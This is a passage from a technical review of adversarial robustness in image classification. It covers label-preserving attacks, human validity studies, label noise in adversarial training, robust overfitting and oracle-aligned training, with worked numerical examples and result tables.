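Addepalli and colleagues keep the ℓ∞ bound and subtract a penalty from the loss:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − λ × LPIPS(x, x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

LPIPS is a learned measure of visual difference, computed here with an adversarially trained network. The attacker runs PGD as usual but follows the gradient of the whole expression, where λ sets how heavily visible changes are penalized.

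Suppose that an attacker has found three altered versions of a cat photograph, all within the bound. The numbers are made up.

| Candidate | Loss | LPIPS | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now looks like a bird; model answers "bird" | 3.0 | 1.2 | **3.0** | 1.8 | −9.0 |
| Still a cat, with odd fur; model answers "dog" | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.2 | **1.9** | −0.8 |
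| Almost unchanged; model answers "cat" | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.35 | **−0.1** |

Without a penalty, the attacker picks the bird, which is an invalid image. At λ = 1, the attacker picks the cat with odd fur, a valid image that fools the model. At λ = 10, the attacker picks the almost unchanged cat, and the attack fails. The useful values of λ in this example are between about 0.9 and 7.2.

The range differs between photographs. If the bird had an LPIPS of only 0.5, it would score 2.5 at λ = 1 and still win. Addepalli and colleagues therefore aim for the smallest λ that keeps the original label for most images, which leaves some invalid ones. They chose λ = 1 after inspecting examples with bounds of up to 32/255. At that setting, the attacked images resembled the originals, and the perturbations lost the smooth look typical of attacks on robust models. At λ = 2, the examples they display no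 longer fooled the model.

They also tried a penalty computed by the network they had trained to recognise perturbations that follow the shapes in an image. In both cases, they judged the results by eye. They focused on larger bounds because they assumed that the original label always still fits at 8/255. Their examples therefore give little evidence about the images that Bartoldson and colleagues found.

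Addepalli and colleagues state a theorem that, for some λ above zero, the best perturbation preserves the label. Their proof lets λ grow until the penalty dominates. The best perturbation must then leave the robust network's features almost unchanged, so they argue that the class can't have changed. But λ may have to be so large that the attack no longer fools the model, as in the last column of the table. The proof also assumes that a change of class always changes a robust network's features. The MNIST experiments make this doubtful, because robust networks' predictions stayed the same on digits that people relabelled.

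To test models at 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues used attacks that need no gradients, and treated these as label-preserving. They combined Square Attack with RayS, a search that makes up to 10,000 queries per image. The network that gave 20% of images their original label under a gradient attack did so for 27% under these two. The gradient attack may have produced invalid images, which a label-preserving attack should avoid, or the slower searches may have missed valid ones. Only labels from people can distinguish between these explanations.

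### A hard perceptual limit

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* makes the perceptual distance a limit instead of a price:

maximise L(f(x′), y) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where x′ is the attacked image and d is the LPIPS distance, here the straight-line distance between the two images' features. This limit replaces the norm bound, so single pixel values may change a lot.

The paper describes two ways to search. One is a version of PGD. At each step, the attacker estimates how strongly the features respond to every pixel, takes the step that raises the loss most for a given change in the features, and moves the image back if it has gone over the limit. The other, called the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, maximises

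L(f(x′), y) − λ × max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

Unlike Addepalli and colleagues' penalty, this one is zero until the image exceeds the limit. The attacker adjusts λ until the search finds an image within the limit that fools the model. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this attack cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4% at a strength the researchers describe as imperceptible.

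If the changes are invisible, the original labels should still fit. But participants in the paper's human study judged only how perceptible the changes were, not what the images showed. The paper also acknowledges that the point at which people notice a change may differ from image to image, so its limit has the same weakness as a fixed radius.

The attacker can compute d with the network under attack or with a separate one. If the attacker uses the network under attack, a limit of 0.5 may allow quite different changes for different models, which makes their scores hard to compare. Using a separate network means d is measured the same way for every model, but the attacker may then find changes that this network fails to detect.

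### Generative models

Another approach is to learn what variations of a picture look like. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, describe an attack as drawing images at random from a product of two distributions:

p_adv(x′) ∝ p_vic(x′) × p_dis(x′).

The first factor, p_vic, is high when the model gives x′ the attacker's chosen label, and p_dis is high when x′ resembles the original. An image with a p_vic of 0.9 and a p_dis of 0.01 has a product of 0.009, so it is less likely to be drawn than one with values of 0.3 and 0.2, whose product is 0.06. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, much like the sum of the loss and penalty above. If p_dis depends on the squared ℓ2 distance, it is a bell curve centred on the original image. Zhang and colleagues replace that curve with a generative model, a network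 trained to produce images.

For MNIST, the attacker rotates, shifts and bends one digit many times and trains the model on the results. The attacker then starts from an image and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the product, adding some random noise. For ImageNet, the attacker takes a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, and trains it further on the one photograph under attack. At every step of generating a new picture, the attacker nudges it towards an image that the classifier gets wrong.

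In the MNIST experiment, Zhang and colleagues attacked 20 test images per digit, once for each of the nine wrong labels, giving 1,800 attacked images per method. They tuned each method so that about 90% of its images still showed the original digit, and asked five people to name the digits.

| Method | People named the original digit | Fooled the adversarially trained network under attack | Fooled a certified defence |
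|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.4% | 25.3% | 10.7% |
| stAdv, which bends the image | 90.1% | 29.4% | 20.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 92.6% | 100.0% | 39.2% |

Comparing strength at roughly equal label preservation is a good design, because an attack can't score well by drawing a different digit. The 100% is less impressive than it looks, since the method discards images that don't fool the network. But the images also fooled the certified defence more often, which the method had not selected them for. About 7% of the answers still did not match the original digit, so the constraint did not eliminate invalid images.

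How well the constraint works also depends on the training examples. Including large rotations would make a 9 count as a variation of a 6. When the model under attack is robust, p_vic itself gives higher probability to images that look like the target class. Zhang and colleagues saw traces of both digits when they used the simple bell curve. Their method reduces this effect but requires training or adjusting a generative model for every image, which they acknowledge is slow.

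In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) try to protect the main object by diverting part of the attack to a second, less prominent object, the carrier. They generate a picture of, say, a particular cat and add the carrier to it. The attacker rescales each step to a fixed overall size, so the more a step changes the carrier, the less it changes the cat. If the gradient has size 3 on the cat and 0 elsewhere, the cat receives the whole step. If a carrier adds a gradient of size 4, the total is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the cat receives three fifths of the step.

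Three people chose the main subject of each of 5,400 attacked images from four labels, which included the original subject and the attacker's target. The majority picked the original subject for 5,398 of the images. This is the best result for any of these attacks, but the task was easier than judging validity on CIFAR-10. The images were large, the changes to them had no norm bound, and people had only four choices.

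The model's answer may also be right, because in a third of the images the researchers asked for a carrier from the target class. If the attack adds a school bus behind the cat and the model answers "school bus", both labels fit the picture. Other networks ranked the target among their top five answers for 34% to 55% of these images, compared with 3% to 7% when the carrier was a different kind of object. The images with a different carrier are therefore better evidence of real errors. With one of the three methods, a standard ImageNet network still gave the target label to 96.5% of them.

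### People during and after the attack

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, put people inside the search, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. They write the problem as

minimise d_per(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where d_per stands for how different the two images look to a person. It needs no numerical value, because people only have to put images in order. A program generates up to 20 altered images, a person picks the ones closest to the original, and the program generates the next batch around those choices. About ten such questions were enough to find an image that the network misclassified. The method also worked on networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks.

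People pick the closest candidates but don't say what the images show. They have to choose some even if every candidate in a batch looks more like a dog than a cat. Letting them answer "none of these is still a cat" would bring the method much closer to the ideal attack.

A simpler approach is to run the attack without people and have judges check the results afterwards, as in Brown and colleagues' bird-or-bicycle contest. This controls validity well but gives the attacker no guidance on avoiding invalid images, so a single bad attack can remove a photograph from the test.

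An evaluator could reduce that loss by making ten attacked versions of each photograph, with different methods and strengths, and counting an error if any version both fools the model and passes the judges. For the 2,629 photographs in the CIFAR-10 study, three judges would have to give about 79,000 answers. That is feasible for evaluating a few leading models but not for adversarial training, which uses new attacks at every step.

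### Invisible, natural and valid

Papers on these attacks often treat three different properties as one. A change is invisible if people can't tell the attacked picture from the original. An attacked picture is natural if it looks unedited to someone who hasn't seen the original, and valid if the original label still fits. An invisible change leaves the picture valid, but a natural-looking picture may no longer fit its original label, and a valid picture can look obviously fake.

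In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) attack ImageNet photographs by recolouring them with a network that normally adds colour to black-and-white pictures. When they let the attack choose any colours, it turned a grey road blue, and the classifier labelled the image a tench, a fish that often appears in photographs with blue water. The picture looked unnatural, but the car on the road was still easy to recognise. To make the results more realistic, they then kept the original colours in regions where few others are plausible. Even a realistic result may not fit its original label, because recolouring a lemon green could produce a natural photograph of a lime.

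The human studies differ accordingly.

| Study | What people did | Property tested |
|---|---|---|
| *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* | Strengthened a change until they noticed it | Invisibility |
| Bhattad and colleagues | Judged how realistic images looked | Naturalness |
| Zhang and colleagues, ImageNet | Picked the edited photograph from a pair | Whether editing shows |
| Zhang and colleagues, MNIST | Named the digit | Validity |
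| Jiang and colleagues | Chose the main subject from four labels | Close to validity |

In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet test, people mistook the original photograph for the edited one 25% to 31% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. For rival methods, the rate was 3% to 17%. The new attack is therefore harder to spot, but an attack with a 3% rate could still have preserved every label, because an edit can be noticeable without making the label wrong.

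Fazlija and colleagues propose a definition with three separate conditions. The most common human label must be the same before and after the attack, the model must disagree with that label, and people's average rating of whether the image looks modified must stay within a set tolerance. Testing whether a classifier gives the right answer requires only the two conditions on labels. The definition also assumes that the original image has exactly one correct label, because otherwise an attacker could claim success by pushing the model towards another object in the picture.

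### The circularity objection

A program V(x′, y) that could always tell whether the label y fits an attacked image x′ could serve as a perfect robust classifier, since running it with each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels would reveal the one that fits. There would then be little reason to use it to test weaker classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues' proof about aligned distances supports the same conclusion, and Addepalli and colleagues accept that a distance that matches human perception is as hard to find as a network that matches human labels.

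The objection holds for a judge that receives only the classifier's input. But an evaluator also has the clean photograph x and its label y, so the judge can be a program V(x, x′, y) that compares x with the attacked version x′. Checking whether a cat has turned into something else is easier than identifying an image from scratch. Such a judge can't simply be turned into a classifier, because a classifier in use receives a new image without a clean, labelled copy. Stored photographs couldn't replace that copy, because the judge has to be reliable only for pairs within 8/255 of each other, and new photographs are rarely that close to stored ones.

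A judge may also be slow. This matters less to the argument, because a slow robust classifier would still be robust, but it matters in practice because an evaluator can spend minutes on an image that a self-driving car must classify at once. People are slow judges of this kind, and the definition of validity already depends on their judgments.

The option to abstain helps more, because an attack needs only one valid perturbation per photograph and can discard the doubtful ones, whereas a classifier has to label every image. Suppose a cautious judge confirms 1,500 of a model's 2,629 failures as valid, rejects 400 and is unsure about the rest. If the judge's confirmations are right, the model's accuracy under valid attacks is at most 85%, however the unsure cases turn out. If the judge wrongly rejects a valid image, this limit still holds but is looser than it could be.

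These advantages show that a judge can be useful without being a robust classifier, but they don't show that anyone can build such a judge. Giving a program the clean image can even cause errors, because the program may detect enough of the original cat's outline to label the attacked image "cat" when a person who sees only the attacked image would say "dog".

### Attacks that exploit the judge

A judge that makes few mistakes on ordinary attacked images may make many more when an attacker searches for images that fool the model and pass the judge. Such an image counts as a success even if the judge accepted it by mistake.

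The perceptual version of PGD favors changes that have little effect on the features used by LPIPS, even if people would notice them. Suppose an attacker can change an image in two ways that raise the loss equally, but the features respond ten times as strongly to one as to the other. The best step under the LPIPS limit then goes 100 times as far in the direction with the weaker response. This suits the attacker if people also barely notice that change. If people would see a different animal, however, LPIPS has failed to limit a change that makes the original label wrong.

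If LPIPS is computed with a network unrelated to the model under attack, the attacker can look for changes that affect the model and people but not that network. Addepalli and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their training method by computing LPIPS with an averaged copy of the model. A change that affects neither the copy nor the model doesn't help the attacker.

Human judges can also accept invalid images if an attacker tries often enough. If a panel wrongly accepts 5% of invalid images, and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who submits 20 invalid versions of a photograph has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. An evaluator who lets the attacker try many versions should therefore show the accepted ones to a second panel that was not involved in the search. The same check works when a program decides which images to accept. If new judges would relabel 10% of the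 images the program accepted, the evaluator can estimate how many of the model's recorded errors are not real errors.

### No validity-constrained attack yet for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet

As of late 2026, no published attack for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet appears to combine the usual norm bound with a tested constraint on the true label. Addepalli and colleagues' penalised attack comes closest on CIFAR-10, because it keeps the bound and tries to preserve the label, but it has not been tested with people. Salamati and colleagues collected human judgments on CIFAR-10, but asked about similarity rather than the label. On ImageNet, Jiang and colleagues have the best human results, but they generated their images without a norm bound. Scionis and colleagues proposed a framework in 2026 as an alternative to AutoAttack, but it still defines success by the model's answer alone.

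As a first test, researchers could run the existing penalised attack at 8/255 against Bartoldson and colleagues' model, on the 727 photographs that AutoAttack made invalid, and ask new judges to name what they see. If the model misclassified an altered photograph that the judges still gave its original label, that would be an error that removing the invalid images had hidden. If the attack failed on a photograph, a stronger search might still find a valid perturbation.

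## Adversarial training on images whose label has changed

Invalid images distort scores when used in tests and change the network itself when used in training. Adversarial training keeps the original label on every attacked image. If an attack makes a horse look like a dog, the network learns to classify an image that looks like a dog as a horse. It may then fail to respond to changes that people notice, as the robust MNIST networks did, or get worse at recognising ordinary dogs.

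The direct evidence that a training attack can blur an image's label is a single picture, the horse from Bartoldson and colleagues' study that could pass for a dog after the ten-step training attack. They call the finding preliminary. The picture comes from the test set, and a stronger attack had already changed its class, so it doesn't show how often training attacks blur labels. Invalid images are probably rarer in training than under AutoAttack, because the training attack is weaker and a network early in training is not yet robust. But the best model trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, so even a rate of 0.1% would mean 500,000 wrong labels. Researchers could estimate the rate by saving a few hundred random attacked images at several stages of training and asking people to label them.

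### A lower bound on wrong labels

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat the problem as label noise, meaning wrong labels in a training set. They give each image x a distribution of true labels, P(Y | x), instead of a single class. This distribution can be read as the share of people who would choose each class. The training set also has a distribution of assigned labels, P(Ỹ | x). An attack shifts the true distribution, but the assigned distribution stays the same because the attacked image keeps the clean image's label.

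They measure the mismatch by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences over all classes:

‖P − Q‖ = ½ Σ |P(j) − Q(j)|

Their lemma states that, for N training images and with probability at least 1 − γ,

share of wrong labels ≥ average of ‖P(Ỹ | x) − P(Y | x)‖ − √( ln(2/γ) / 2N ).

The last term allows for chance. With 50,000 images and γ = 0.05, it is only 0.006.

Suppose a training set contains many similar pictures of cats and dogs, with these probabilities:

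| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| True labels of the clean pictures | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Assigned labels of the attacked pictures | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| True labels of the attacked pictures | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The distance between the last two rows is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. If 90% of the attacked pictures have the label "cat" but only 60% are cats, at least 30% must have the wrong label. The share can be higher. For example, it would be 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% if the assigned and true labels were independent.

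Label noise in this sense is broader than invalidity. If 60% of people see a cat in each attacked picture labeled "cat", every picture is valid by majority vote, yet under the lemma at least 30% of the labels count as wrong. Adversarial training could therefore have a lot of label noise without producing many invalid images.

The lemma applies only if the attack shifts the true label distribution. Dong and colleagues prove that it does when the attack targets a classifier whose outputs equal the true probabilities. Their lower bound on the label noise rises with the uncertainty of the clean labels and, at least for small radii, with the attack's radius. If everyone agrees on the label of every clean image, the bound is zero or negative, so the theorem does not guarantee any noise.

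They argue that adversarial training brings real networks' outputs close to the true probabilities. The error depends on how many regions about as wide as the attack's bound are needed to cover the training set. CIFAR-10 photographs are so far apart that nearly every one would need its own region. The formula then allows an error above 1, the largest possible distance between two distributions. Using larger regions also adds to the error. The theory makes label noise plausible, but we cannot use it to estimate how much CIFAR-10 training produces.

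### Robust overfitting

Dong and colleagues use label noise to explain robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes this as continued adversarial training that improves the loss on attacked training images but worsens robust test performance. In one of Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 47.35% to 41.42% by the end of training, while accuracy on clean images rose from 82.67% to 84.91%. A network that memorises wrong labels would be expected to deteriorate in roughly this way.

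One experiment separated the effect of the labels from the rest of adversarial training by attacking 5,000 training images once, using an already robust network, and then training a new network on the results in the ordinary way. With attacks of size 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted, while a network trained on the clean images did not. Random noise caused no overfitting even at 80/255, so changing the pixels is not enough by itself to cause it.

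Other results fit the same explanation. Robust overfitting depends on the radius and on how clear the training images are, as the theorem predicts. When Dong and colleagues trained a large network for far longer than usual, its robust test error fell, rose, and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set). In ordinary training, this pattern often requires a large share of wrong labels.

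None of these experiments tested what people saw in the attacked images. An attack on a robust network adds patterns from other classes, and some of those patterns may affect only networks. Random noise contains neither the patterns people recognize nor those that affect only networks, so the comparison doesn't show whether the overfitting came from changes that people would see.

Dong and colleagues also tried to correct the labels. They first train one network adversarially, then use its predictions on attacked images to soften the labels for a second network:

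new label = λ × first network's prediction + (1 − λ) × original label

If the first network gives an attacked image of a cat 70% "cat" and 30% "dog", and λ is 0.8, the new label is 76% "cat" and 24% "dog". Another setting, the temperature, controls how confident the first network's predictions are. An automatic procedure chooses both settings using images held out from training.

| Labels for CIFAR-10 training | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
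|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| Softened, fixed settings | 48.76% | 46.33% |
| Softened, automatic settings | 49.05% | 48.80% |

The softened labels almost eliminate the decline, but they raise the best score by only 1.7 points, so stopping the original training at its peak would give most of the benefit. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the first network's predictions may be inaccurate for individual images, and that training it requires extra computation.

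Softened labels could also help for reasons unrelated to what the images show. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that researchers still have no unified account of why softened labels work. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) challenges the explanation based on image content more directly, attributing robust overfitting to the memorisation of "unlearnable" training images. When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels of those images, the network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on them in training, and its robust accuracy on test images followed the same curve as with the original labels.

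If slightly wrong labels caused the decline, completely random ones should have made it worse. The two accounts could both be right if attacks had already made the labels of these images nearly useless, so that shuffling them changed little. In that case, people should find attacked versions of the "unlearnable" images much harder to label than attacked versions of the other images. If people label both groups equally well, something other than changed labels makes the "unlearnable" images hard for the network.

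### The cost of a larger radius

Conflicts between labels and images should become more common as the radius grows. At 16/255, standard training still teaches a network to call Addepalli and colleagues' deer-like frog a frog. They trained the same small network at two radii:

| Training radius | Clean images | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% |
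| 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% |

Training at the larger radius lowers clean accuracy by 16 points and makes the network slightly less robust at 8/255 as well. Addepalli and colleagues attribute this to the conflicting labels, but larger attacks also make training harder in general. An existing method that trains first at 8/255 and then briefly at 16/255 reached 72.04% clean accuracy, recovering about 7 of the 16 points without changing any labels.

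### Oracle-aligned training

Addepalli and colleagues propose oracle-aligned adversarial training, which raises the radius gradually and treats the largest attacks differently. The following schedule is for a run of 110 epochs with a maximum radius of 16/255.

| Epochs | Radius | What the network learns from |
|---|---|---|
| 1–27 | 4/255 | Ordinary attacks |
| 28–82 | Rises from 4/255 to 12/255 | Ordinary attacks |
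| 83–110 | Rises from 12/255 to 16/255 | Two kinds of attack in alternate batches |

Throughout training, the network learns the original labels of the clean images. Up to epoch 82, a second loss term also pushes its output on each attacked image towards its output on the clean version.

From epoch 83, half of the batches use the attack with an LPIPS penalty meant to preserve the label. The penalty's weight rises from 0 to 1, and the target is still the network's output on the clean image.

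The other batches use an ordinary attack, which may change the label. The attacker first makes a heavily attacked version of the image, at a radius of at least 16/255, and then clips the perturbation to the current radius. The target for the clipped version is a mixture:

target = α × output on the clean image + (1 − α) × output on the heavily attacked image

α falls from 1 to 0.8 by the end of training. Suppose the network gives a clean frog 90% "frog" and 10% "deer", and the heavily attacked version 20% and 80%. At α = 0.8, the target is 76% "frog" and 24% "deer".

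The correction is cautious. Even if the network classified the heavily attacked version as a deer with complete confidence, the target would still be 72% "frog". The network therefore learns to be less confident in the old label, whereas an ideal model would switch to the new one. The correction also starts late, because Addepalli and colleagues treat attacks up to 12/255 as imperceptible when setting the schedule, although elsewhere they put that limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found at 8/255 would not count as a problem under either limit.

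The main comparison is with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a strong earlier method that oracle-aligned training builds on. AWP perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images during training. The test at the larger radius again combines Square Attack and RayS.

| CIFAR-10 network | Method | Clean images | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Square Attack and RayS, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 27.20% |
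| Small | Oracle-aligned | 80.24% | 50.88% | 29.56% |
| Large | AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% |
| Large | Oracle-aligned | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% |

Robust accuracy improves at both radii, and accuracy on clean images barely drops. Training the small network takes just over seven hours on one processor with either method.

### How much of the gain comes from the labels

Addepalli and colleagues also trained versions of the small network without some parts of the method, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the gradual schedule from that of the two parts that deal with labels.

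| Version | Clean images | Gradient attack, 8/255 | Gradient attack, 16/255 | Square Attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius of 16/255, neither label part | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |
| Gradual radius, neither label part | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
| Gradual radius, mixed target only | 78.47% | 50.60% | 24.05% | 31.37% |
| Gradual radius, LPIPS penalty only | 79.29% | 50.60% | 23.65% | 31.23% |
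| Full method | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |

Clean accuracy rises by 8.6 points from the first row to the last, 5.5 from the gradual schedule and 3.1 from the label parts. At 8/255, the schedule adds 2.9 points of robust accuracy and the label parts add 0.9. A larger perturbation in the AWP step, which is an unrelated change, also adds 0.9 points at 8/255.

Even the 3.1 points may not all come from keeping the labels correct. The LPIPS penalty also weakens the training attack, and training against weaker attacks generally leaves a network more accurate on clean images, whether or not the labels still fit. A fair control would weaken the attack by the same amount without trying to preserve the class.

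If the label parts only taught the network to follow real changes of class, its accuracy should fall under gradient attacks, which can change the class, but hold steady under Square Attack. At 16/255, accuracy falls by 2.2 points under the gradient attack and by 0.9 points under Square Attack. The drop under Square Attack is well beyond the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.14 points, so the network seems to have lost some genuine robustness along with some unwanted robustness.

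As further evidence, Addepalli and colleagues report that their advantage over AWP grows with the contrast of the test images. High-contrast photographs seem to keep their class at 16/255, so a label-respecting method should do best on them. But the comparison covers the whole method, including the schedule, and contrast is only a rough substitute for human labels.

### Limiting the training attack

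Another option is to keep the original labels and restrict the attacks. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, give each training image its own perturbation radius, because a small perturbation can change the class of some images. They report better accuracy on clean images and a marginal drop in robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from training, but that would require a program that can recognise them.

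Redgrave and Czajka restrict where the attack may act. Their salient information preserving adversarial training uses a map M, which is 1 for the values that matter most to the classification and 0 elsewhere. The attack then becomes

δ′ = δ × (1 − M),

so the most important values stay untouched. For CIFAR-10, the map comes from the gradient of a robust network and covers the smallest set of values that accounts for half of the gradient's total size. If four values had gradients of size 5, 3, 1 and 1, the map would protect only the first.

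They aim to let networks learn useful but fragile features, and they don't discuss changed labels. Still, an attack that can't change the most important parts of a horse in an image should be less likely to make it look like a dog. They compare their method with standard adversarial training and with an earlier method that reduces the attack outside the important regions, which is nearly the opposite of theirs.

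| CIFAR-10 network | Training attack | Clean images | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 74.39% | 28.40% |
| ResNet-18 | Important regions protected | 82.34% | 35.10% |
| ResNet-18 | Weaker outside important regions | 79.99% | 34.89% |
| WideResNet-34 | Standard | 83.85% | 45.52% |
| WideResNet-34 | Important regions protected | 86.07% | 36.50% |
| WideResNet-34 | Weaker outside important regions | 78.48% | 33.84% |

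Protecting the important regions improves both scores on the smaller network but lowers robust accuracy by 9 points on the larger one. The improvement on the smaller network is doubtful because its standard version scores only 28.40%, while Addepalli and colleagues got 48.68% from standard training of a ResNet-18. The two opposite restrictions also give almost the same robust accuracy on the smaller network, which suggests that much of the gain comes from weakening the attack and little from where it acts.

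A set of bird photographs allows a cleaner test, because people had outlined the birds. Protecting everything inside the outline should almost guarantee that the species label still fits. A ResNet-50 trained with these outlines labelled 52.28% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 34.63% after standard training, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 rose slightly, from 4.59% to 5.04%. With maps from a network, which often included background objects such as feeders, clean accuracy was higher, at 57.21%, but robust accuracy fell to 1.64%. Protecting the whole bird is also stricter than preserving its label requires, because it excludes from training many harmless changes that an attacker could make to the bird.
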